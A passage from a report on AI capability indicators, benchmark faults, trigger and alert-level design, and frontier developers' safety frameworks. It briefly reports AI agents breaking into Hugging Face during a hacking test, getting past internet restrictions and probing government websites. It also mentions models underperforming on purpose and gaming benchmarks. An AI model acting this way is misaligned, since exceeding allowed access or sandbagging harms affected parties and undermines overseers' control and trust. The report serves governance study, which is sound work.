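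The dashboard's previous best score may also come from a different test. The dashboard lists it as 75.7%, by OpenAI's o3 model, but appliedAI Institute's longer document attributes that score to "ARC-AGI", the name of the easier first version. If the longer document is right, the dashboard has combined two tests into one series, and the apparent rise from 75.7% to 84.6% doesn't measure the speed of progress.

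SWE-bench Verified had a more serious fault. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped using the test in February after auditing 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole test, so a model could write correct code for every problem and still score well below 95%. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so a very high score might partly reflect memorization.

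In August the dashboard still described the test as a gold standard and used it to distinguish the projections. One passage linked acceleration to a score above 95%, and another to a score above 90%. The institute would also re-estimate its probabilities if scores on SWE-bench and two other tests of AI agents were all above 90% at once. If developers stop publishing SWE-bench scores, that condition could remain unmet no matter how reliable agents become.

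The institute discloses that it generates its readings with AI-based methods under expert supervision, and it publishes its sources, which lets readers find these faults. The same faults could persist much longer in an internal dashboard that only a few managers see.

### The limits of METR's measurements

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it can still saturate if the test tasks aren't long enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the estimate comes from a curve fitted to a model's results. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% or 80% success near or beyond the edge of the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the chart in May 2026, had already reached at least 16 hours.

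METR had enlarged the set only a few months earlier, from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The additions tightened the estimates for recent models, but 31 is still a small sample. If a model completed half of 31 independent tasks, the 95% range for its true success rate would run from roughly 32% to 68%, compared with about 24% to 76% for 14 tasks.

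Small samples also leave more room for the analyst's choices to affect the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% reduction delays any given level by about six weeks, which matters little for long-range planning. It matters more to an organisation that has promised to act at an exact figure, because a reading of 11 hours could become 9 without any change in the model.

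*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the sharper criticism that a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on work similar to METR's tasks, even without meaning to. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, and the topics of those tasks were public. A commenter accepted that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but pointed to six years of earlier data and to similar trends in other datasets. This seems a fair reply about the general trend, but it doesn't make the figure for any single model reliable.

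The trend itself also needs regular checks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased since 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. appliedAI Institute's dashboard still used a doubling time of seven months in August. From 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 80 working hours around September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or around October 2026 if it doubled every 89 days.

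The earlier example of a trigger for software projects of several weeks also had a lower bound of 80 hours, five times the length at which METR considers its present measurements unreliable. An organisation with such a trigger should check whether METR has released a set of longer tasks. If not, it should find another way to observe the event, such as giving models real projects of that length.

### Retiring and replacing an indicator

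When an organisation adopts an indicator, it should also decide when to retire it. Whoever is responsible for the indicator should write down the question it is meant to help answer, the reading expected in each scenario and by what date, and the conditions for retiring it. For a test with a percentage score, one condition might be that the best system reaches 85%. The exact figure is a judgement, but it should leave enough time to find and try out a replacement. A more general condition is that the likely next reading would no longer favour any scenario the organisation still takes seriously over the others.

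Some faults justify suspending an indicator at once. A credible audit may find errors in the test, as OpenAI's did, or a developer may turn out to have had special access to the test. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. An organisation can give such a score less weight without proving that anyone cheated.

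Difficult tests can quickly become less useful too. Sarma and colleagues report rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 as well, although it is harder than the first version. They recommend using a portfolio of tests that lose their usefulness at different rates. A deployer could add a private test built from its own past cases, since developers can't train on cases they have never seen. If models eventually solve nearly all of them, the deployer will have learned something useful about its own work.

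An organisation that replaces an indicator should run the old and new ones on the same models for a while. When METR changed its set of tasks, its horizon estimates changed too, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. An organisation that added the new figures to the old series could mistake a change in the indicator for a change in AI capabilities. It is safer to start a new series and use the overlap to compare the two.

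Each reading should include the date of the measurement and the date the page was last updated. On the day an indicator is removed, its owner should find and rewrite every scenario description and trigger that refers to it.

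## Setting triggers and the time needed to act on them

Even a well-chosen indicator is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Suppose a hospital decides to strengthen its defences "if AI becomes much better at hacking". Every manager can support this policy because it commits none of them to anything. They can disagree for years about what "much better" means, and nobody is responsible for raising the question.

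### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has seven parts: an indicator, a level, a measurement interval, an owner, a deadline, an action and a condition for standing down. Suppose the hospital's security team estimates that a skilled intruder needs 16 hours, or two working days, to get from the first compromised computer to the patient records. The hospital therefore treats a 50% time horizon of 16 hours as dangerous. METR measures the horizon on software tasks, not break-ins, so it is only a stand-in, but the hospital can use it to replace its vague policy with a complete trigger.

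| Part | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Longest 50% time horizon that METR has published for any model |
| Level | 5.7 hours, using METR's central estimate |
| Measurement interval | Every three months |
| Owner | Chief operating officer, with a named deputy |
| Deadline | A decision within one month of the reading |
| Action | Separate the records system from the rest of the network, which takes two months |
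| Standing down | Outside testers fail to reach the records, or METR corrects the reading to below 5.7 hours |

For the last entry, it makes more sense to close the trigger once the safeguard works than to wait for the time horizon to fall again. The best available model rarely gets worse, so a hospital that waited might never stand down.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the leading ones, contains nearly all of these parts. The developer fills in score limits for tests of general ability, biology, hacking and AI research. A named team runs the tests. Every three to six months the developer gives an outside auditor the scores and a forecast of when its models will reach the limits. If a model reaches one, the team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that stricter measures apply immediately, including detailed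 tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer has four weeks from the start of those tests to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it halts frontier development until it can.

The detailed tests recur at least every six months, and whenever a new model has four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. Effective computing power accounts for better training methods as well as more hardware. Deployers could also take readings on a regular schedule and add one whenever there is an event such as a supplier releasing a new model.

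A trigger's owner needs enough authority to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a review of practice among the industry body's members, reports that most leading developers keep the people who test models separate from those who build them. The person who decides what to do about the results typically has the power to stop a release or a training run, and formally accepts any remaining risk. If several teams share that responsibility, none of them may be accountable. In the hospital, the chief operating officer owns the trigger because the security team can read METR's chart but probably can't order other departments to rebuild their network connections.

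### Working back from the dangerous level

The hospital sets its trigger at 5.7 hours, although the danger lies at 16, because it needs time to respond. A trigger set below the dangerous level for this reason is an *alert level*. How far below depends on the *response lag*, the time from a change in capability to a working response. This includes time to measure the change, decide what to do and carry out the decision. With quarterly readings, the hospital may learn of a change three months late. It then takes up to a month to decide and two months to do the work, for a total of up to six months.

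Let *X* be the dangerous level, *L* the response lag in months and *D* the doubling time in months. If the horizon is at the alert level *A* when the lag begins, it will have grown to *A* × 2^(*L*/*D*) when the response is ready. The response is just in time if this equals *X*, so:

*A* = *X* / 2^(*L*/*D*)

The alert level is half the dangerous level if the lag is one doubling time, and a quarter if the lag is two.

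The doubling time is harder to estimate. In its January 2026 update, METR gave 196 days (which it rounds to seven months) for the series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent figure at roughly four months, down from seven. Anthropic develops the Claude models and benefits when people expect rapid progress, so it isn't a neutral source, but its estimate is close to METR's 131 days.

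| Assumed doubling time | Basis | Doublings in six months | Alert level for a 16-hour danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 0.86 | 8.8 hours |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 1.39 | 6.1 hours |
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent pace | 1.50 | 5.7 hours |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 2.05 | 3.9 hours |

Changing the test tasks alone can change these alert levels. METR's older tasks gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days, which would put the alert level at 5.0 hours, instead of the 3.9 hours that follows from the 89 days measured on its new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also gave no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, so 3.9 hours is better treated as a cautious choice than as a precise result.

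All four levels assume steady exponential growth over the six months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Presumably developers could then no longer increase that share as quickly. Anthropic accepts that the curve may flatten but says it has not yet seen this in any capability it can measure. If growth slows, the hospital will finish its work early.

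Growth could also speed up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts from a month earlier. The best measured horizon had been about five hours, and extrapolating the older trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

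These dates allow a rough check of the formula. METR's January figures put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours, so the horizon had passed an alert level of 3.9 hours by then, if not earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so the horizon had also passed 5.7 and 8.8 hours by the end of that month. A hospital that used either of those two levels and noticed at once would have had about three months before the 16-hour result appeared, half the time it needed. The formula assumes a smooth curve, but the best published figure rises in steps as new models arrive, and it more than doubled between January and February. A cautious owner could check whether another rise of that size would pass the alert level and, if so, begin the cheaper preparations.

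The readings are also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which included every alert level in the table. The hospital must therefore decide in advance whether to compare the central estimate or the upper end of the interval with its alert levels. If it chooses after seeing the result, it will be tempted to pick whichever is more convenient.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gives another reason to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Developers often test for a dangerous capability with an easier task, such as answering biology questions instead of helping a novice build a weapon. A model that fails the easier task almost certainly lacks the capability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making safeguards compulsory once tests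 suggest that the capability is near. The formula for *A* allows only for the response lag, so an organisation with an imprecise test should set its alert level even lower.

A shorter lag raises the alert level and reduces false alarms. With monthly readings instead of quarterly ones, the hospital's lag would fall from six months to four. At a doubling time of four months, its alert level would rise from 5.7 hours to 8. Developers can measure faster than the hospital. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can compare a new model with earlier ones in days, while tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns. Some developers also run lightweight tests during training to see which models need closer attention. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may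 be underperforming on purpose.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Since nobody knows the true doubling time, any alert level may prove too high or too low. If the hospital chooses 8.8 hours and the horizon then doubles every 89 days, the horizon will reach 16 hours after about two and a half months, and the records will be exposed for another three and a half months. If the hospital chooses 3.9 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, the hospital will finish the work more than eight months early.

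The right alert level depends on the costs of finishing early and finishing late. Suppose the hospital gives a 25% chance to a doubling time of seven months, 50% to four months and 25% to 89 days. Finishing early costs £100,000 in disruption that could have waited. The table shows the expected cost of each alert level for two costs of finishing late. For simplicity, each cost is the same however early or late the hospital finishes.

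| Alert level | Chance of finishing late | Chance of finishing early | Expected cost if late costs £1 million | Expected cost if late costs £150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours | 75% | 0% | £750,000 | £112,500 |
| 5.7 hours | 25% | 25% | £275,000 | £62,500 |
| 3.9 hours | 0% | 75% | £75,000 | £75,000 |

With these probabilities, 3.9 hours is the best choice if finishing late is more than twice as bad as finishing early, and 8.8 hours is best if finishing late is less than half as bad. The entry in the hospital's trigger, 5.7 hours, makes sense only if the hospital thinks neither mistake is more than twice as bad as the other. If a successful attack could close wards, finishing late seems likely to be more than twice as bad, and the hospital should probably set a lower level.

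Sarma and colleagues describe a larger version of this dispute, over whether governments should give extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives soon. Supporters argue that a government caught unprepared could face safety failures and regulatory chaos, while one that prepares too soon still has testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring systems that are useful on any timeline. Opponents point out that precautions can also do harm, in ways that are easier to overlook than a disaster. Compliance costs favour established companies over start-ups, barriers to open-source models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions can severely weaken AI tools that defenders already use.

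The two sides mostly have different actions in mind, the first preparations that are useful even if they come too early, and the second restrictions that burden people immediately. A government can accept both arguments if it sets a separate alert level for each action. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security planning assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building testing capacity too soon. That is a good reason to build the capacity early, but a weaker reason for early limits on what people may publish or sell.

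The hospital can split its response in the same way. At 3.9 hours, it could design the new network, sign a contract and start taking monthly readings. If this cuts the remaining lag to three months, the alert level for the disruptive part of the work rises to about 7.9 hours, even at the fastest doubling time in the table. The hospital would get most of the protection of an early alarm while postponing much of the cost. It would also have fewer full-scale false alarms. After several of those, staff may not take the next alarm seriously.

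### Whether a trigger should decide the response

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to have concrete triggers for reassessment. They suggest reassessing when AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, and when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. At either point, anyone who had planned for slow progress should revise the plan's assumptions. But they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They conclude that thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

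Their two recommendations are compatible, since a promise to reassess doesn't commit anyone to a particular response. But the history they cite is weak evidence against automatic triggers. Few governments, if any, had promised to act when AI passed a professional examination. Governments' inaction therefore doesn't show that such promises fail, and may even suggest that governments are less likely to act without them.

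The alternative is an *if-then commitment*, which has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if they are not. The main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model that can give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to prevent users from obtaining that advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that could warrant such commitments.

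People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon will expect strong safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests. A commitment also gives staff a target to plan for. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team and several other teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a commitment can change behaviour well before the safeguards are required.

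The strongest argument for setting triggers in advance is that people tend to loosen a threshold as they approach it. By the time a model reaches the threshold, its developer has already spent the money and may have competitors close behind, so it has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was too strict. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list. This is consistent with slipping standards, but it is a thought experiment written in hindsight. People may also have learned that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they would have seemed in 2020. Committing early protects against slipping standards but makes it harder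 to adjust a threshold in response to new evidence.

The best argument for judgement at the time is that automatic triggers can give whoever takes the reading a reason to distort it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, in February 2026, one of its reasons was that the serious consequences of crossing a threshold had given the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A severe automatic consequence may therefore leave an organisation with neither an accurate reading nor a response. This is a serious problem for a developer that grades its own models, but it matters much less to the hospital, which reads a figure published by someone else and can't change it. Deployers can therefore rely on automatic triggers more safely than developers can, though developers could narrow the gap by letting outsiders take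 the reading.

The strength of a commitment also depends on the rules for changing it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky argues that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post objects that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. Tests become less useful over time, so an organisation must be able to correct its triggers, but a trigger that it can rewrite after an unwelcome reading does not constrain it. METR's template requires a committee to approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and requires the developer to publish the change. The hospital could add a rule that changes apply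 only to future readings.

A "must reassess" trigger is a middle position that allows for unforeseen circumstances and makes it easier to report a reading honestly, but by itself it is probably unstable. The owner can call a meeting, note the reading and keep the old plan, and after two or three such meetings the trigger will have become a routine agenda item.

A default action would make the position firmer. If the chief operating officer hasn't decided within the month, work on the network begins. She can still decide against the work, but she has to give the board her reasons in writing and name the reading that would change her mind, and the board can overrule her. METR's four-week rule is similar, since development stops unless the developer can confirm its security. But a template can't show how a company would behave under commercial pressure, so there is still little evidence for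 such defaults.

The default should be an action the organisation could take by mistake without serious harm. Separating the hospital's records system is suitable, since doing it unnecessarily costs money but harms no patients. Shutting down the whole network could harm patients, because doctors need it to treat them, so the default there should be a smaller step, such as taking an extra backup and calling a board meeting within 48 hours.

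## How AI developers tie scenarios and forecasts to capability thresholds

The hospital can base its trigger on a figure that METR publishes, but an AI developer has to produce and interpret its own figures, often with a release date approaching. Several large developers have therefore published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards each ability requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

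### From a risk scenario to a safeguard

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which risks to track, using five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research met these criteria. Persuasion did not, so OpenAI deals with political manipulation through its rules on how people may use its products.

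For each risk area, OpenAI writes scenarios and asks what a model would need to be able to do for them to happen. In one cyber scenario, criminals can already break into companies but lack the skilled staff to attack hundreds at once. A model that removed this bottleneck, for instance by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, would reach the threshold OpenAI calls *High*. The next threshold, *Critical*, covers abilities with no ready precedent. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

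OpenAI can't let a model attack a real power station to test these abilities, so it uses automated tests instead and sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for both. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since better tools may later improve the same model's performance. A committee of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer examination by experts.

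A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified what Critical-level safeguards would be, it must halt further development until it has. The company also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. This promise serves as an alert level but has no numerical trigger, so outsiders can't tell whether the work began on time.

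*High* is open to interpretation. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the cyber definition vague and points out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. A tool that let one skilled intruder do the work of ten would be dangerous even if it couldn't complete an attack alone. OpenAI's wording may cover this case, because it lists automation as one way to remove a bottleneck, but the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide. The post expresses less concern about misuse of models that stay on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw them. That reasoning is fair for dishonest customers, but withdrawing a model does little to stop someone who has stolen it.

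### Meta's three levels

Meta has used three levels: moderate, high and critical. In one of its scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory work with biological agents. The moderate and high levels describe how much a model would help such a group towards its goal. The critical level applies when the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and Meta then stops development if it can't reduce the risk. METR reported these levels in December 2025, and Meta may have changed them since.

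Meta's labels show only how far a model would bring someone towards the catastrophic outcome in a scenario. They are easily confused with impact bands. A board that read "moderate" as "moderate harm" would badly misunderstand the report, because the outcome is catastrophic whichever label the model gets.

Meta's critical threshold covers only models that would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a rival releases a model that gives a terrorist the same help, Meta's model no longer meets this condition, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as other models improve. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more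 protective than the other developer.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The three best-known frameworks used to have a similar structure. They now differ most in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.0, as METR described it in December 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Main instrument | High and Critical thresholds | Critical Capability Levels | Safety roadmaps and risk reports |
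| If safeguards are not ready | No release at High; development halts at Critical until standards exist | Conditions for halting release and development | No general duty to pause since February 2026 |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. A model that reaches a threshold might still fail to cause such harm for other reasons, so this approach should produce some false alarms as well as early warnings. The company has separate thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI has no separate threshold for the last of these, but it requires a report on safeguards against such behaviour once a model reaches High or Critical capability in any area the company tracks.

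Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also paired levels with safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

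Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The change reflects competition between developers as well as the worry that severe consequences discourage honest readings of the evidence. If one developer stops and an equally capable rival continues, dangerous models arrive at about the same time, and the more cautious company has less influence over how people use them.

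Critics can reply that the exception applies exactly when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It may also apply most of the time, in which case Anthropic will seldom have to pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, paraphrases Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which may not count as a significant lead.

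The remaining policy relies heavily on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers risk reports and how outside reviewers are chosen and what access they get. It also separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own roadmap. Outside review could make the readings more believable than they were under the old policy. It can't replace a duty to stop, because a reviewer who finds a serious gap can report it but can't halt a training run. Anthropic would probably have struggled to keep its earlier promise to stop, but dropping it left outsiders without a clear standard for judging the company.

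### A cheap first trigger for smaller developers

Few small companies can afford weeks of expert testing for every model. METR's template lets them postpone this testing while their models stay below its score limits, provided they haven't specially trained those models on chemical or biological data.

One of the suggested tests is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. Human experts scored 79% on it, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 50% and require further biological testing only for models that score above that. The test needs to work well only around the limit, so the developer can still use it after the best models have saturated it.

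The condition on training data covers models that the general tests would miss. For example, a small model trained on viral genetic sequences might be very poor at mathematics but still help someone design a pathogen.

The developer forecasts when its models will reach the limits by plotting the scores of past models against the computing power used to train them and extending the line. Suppose its latest model scores 38% on ProtocolQA and each doubling of computing power has added six points. A model trained with four times the computing power, or two doublings, would reach the 50% limit. If the next model will use eight times as much as the latest one, the developer should expect it to cross the limit and book the expert testers before training starts.

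For companies that have crossed a limit, the template distinguishes two test scores. If a model scores below the *early warning threshold*, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. The *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that ability would score. If a model scores between the two, the developer doesn't know whether it has the ability and needs harder tests to find out.

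The template's reference scores come largely from 2024 models, and METR labels them as examples. If a company adapts a strong, freely available model, that model may exceed these limits from the start, making the low-effort tests useless to the company. Raising the limits to keep pace with the best models would be a mistake, because a model doesn't become safer when a rival's model surpasses it. The template is most useful to companies that train modest models from scratch.

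### Risk tiers and forecasts in the European Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers who sign it show compliance with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories define measurable *risk tiers* for each systemic risk they identify. They must define the tiers by capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

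Under the Code, signatories also choose *trigger points*, such as a date or an amount of training, at which they run lighter tests during a model's life. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain the assumptions behind it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Code and a similar Californian law. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. Under the framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

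The highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, which OpenAI's Astra model reached in September 2026. If the tiers haven't changed since, Astra has reached the top of the scale, and OpenAI needs a fourth tier to satisfy Measure 4.1. OpenAI would also need that tier for its forecast, because it can't estimate when it will pass a tier it hasn't defined.

In March 2026, a taskforce on the Code discussed whether developers should pool anonymised forecasts once or twice a year. Developers might be more candid if rivals couldn't see who had predicted what. A pooled forecast could still mislead if it gave only the median. Suppose five developers expect to reach a tier in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. The median is 18 months, but if they are right, the first such model will exist in 6 months. Governments need the earliest estimate most, but it is also the most likely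 to reveal which developer made it, because people in the industry usually know who is ahead.

Annual rounds may also be too infrequent. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in under seven months, so the change could have happened entirely between two rounds.

### Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is speeding up AI research, forecasts based on past progress will predict new capabilities later than they actually arrive. OpenAI gives two ways to recognise its Critical threshold for self-improvement. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If the pace had to last three months, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the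 2024 rate before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The company put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It also assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic makes both measurements itself, and it used its own models to produce the index's ratings.

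The two measures can diverge. Suppose Claude led 26% of the work, measured in hours, and did that part instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the total time. It could still do that if it also helped people with the work they lead, but the index doesn't count that help.

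WPXI reports that METR, an outside group that Anthropic invited to review internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. The estimate is more credible than one from Anthropic alone, but METR relied on what Anthropic showed it, and well-specified tasks leave out the harder work of choosing what to research.

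The baselines also differ. If Anthropic's research in 2025 had been 1.5 times as fast as in 2024, doubling that speed would make it three times as fast as in 2024. A developer that resets the baseline every year could report a doubling each time and not notice that it had passed a fivefold threshold.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. The company says in its governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This approach favours safety when there is doubt, and it also gave OpenAI an early warning for the next level.

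Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at the next level, Critical, in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and extended monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent.

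OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the firm finding on 1 September, 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the training data had included material from the test, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. Because Astra had already reached the top score on the original test, OpenAI probably based its finding mainly on the expert work.

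The precautionary approach worked reasonably well in August. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have lost 25 days in which it tightened its controls. The record for the preceding six months is weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work.

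The August response was also milder than a literal reading of the framework might suggest. The framework requires a halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, but some Astra training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that it hadn't yet made a firm finding and was specifying the safeguards as it went. Its posts describe many individual protections, but no general Critical standard that an outsider could use to check whether they were enough.

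OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding, with tighter limits on its advanced cyber abilities. In the company's own tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has systems that watch for suspicious requests and accounts, but the figure shows why the company couldn't rely on refusals alone.

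### Pauses after thresholds and pauses after incidents

Some of the developers' pauses in 2026 resulted from a threshold decision, and others from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Work held back | Prompt | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | Hugging Face incident | A safety check of each kind of work |
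| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The incident and, by OpenAI's account, Astra's possible Critical abilities | Hardened systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security controls, from 7 August | Possible Critical abilities | Meeting the new controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both | New safety and security requirements in place |
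| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, in September | Incidents involving its agents | Additional safeguards |
| Anthropic: first stage of training for its next model, November to January | Neither | Anthropic's satisfaction with safety progress |

The causes are sometimes hard to separate. Fortune (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, while OpenAI's August post cites both the incident and Astra. For the September pause, the Press Trust of India cited an agent that had got past internet restrictions, and the Associated Press cited agents that had probed American government websites.

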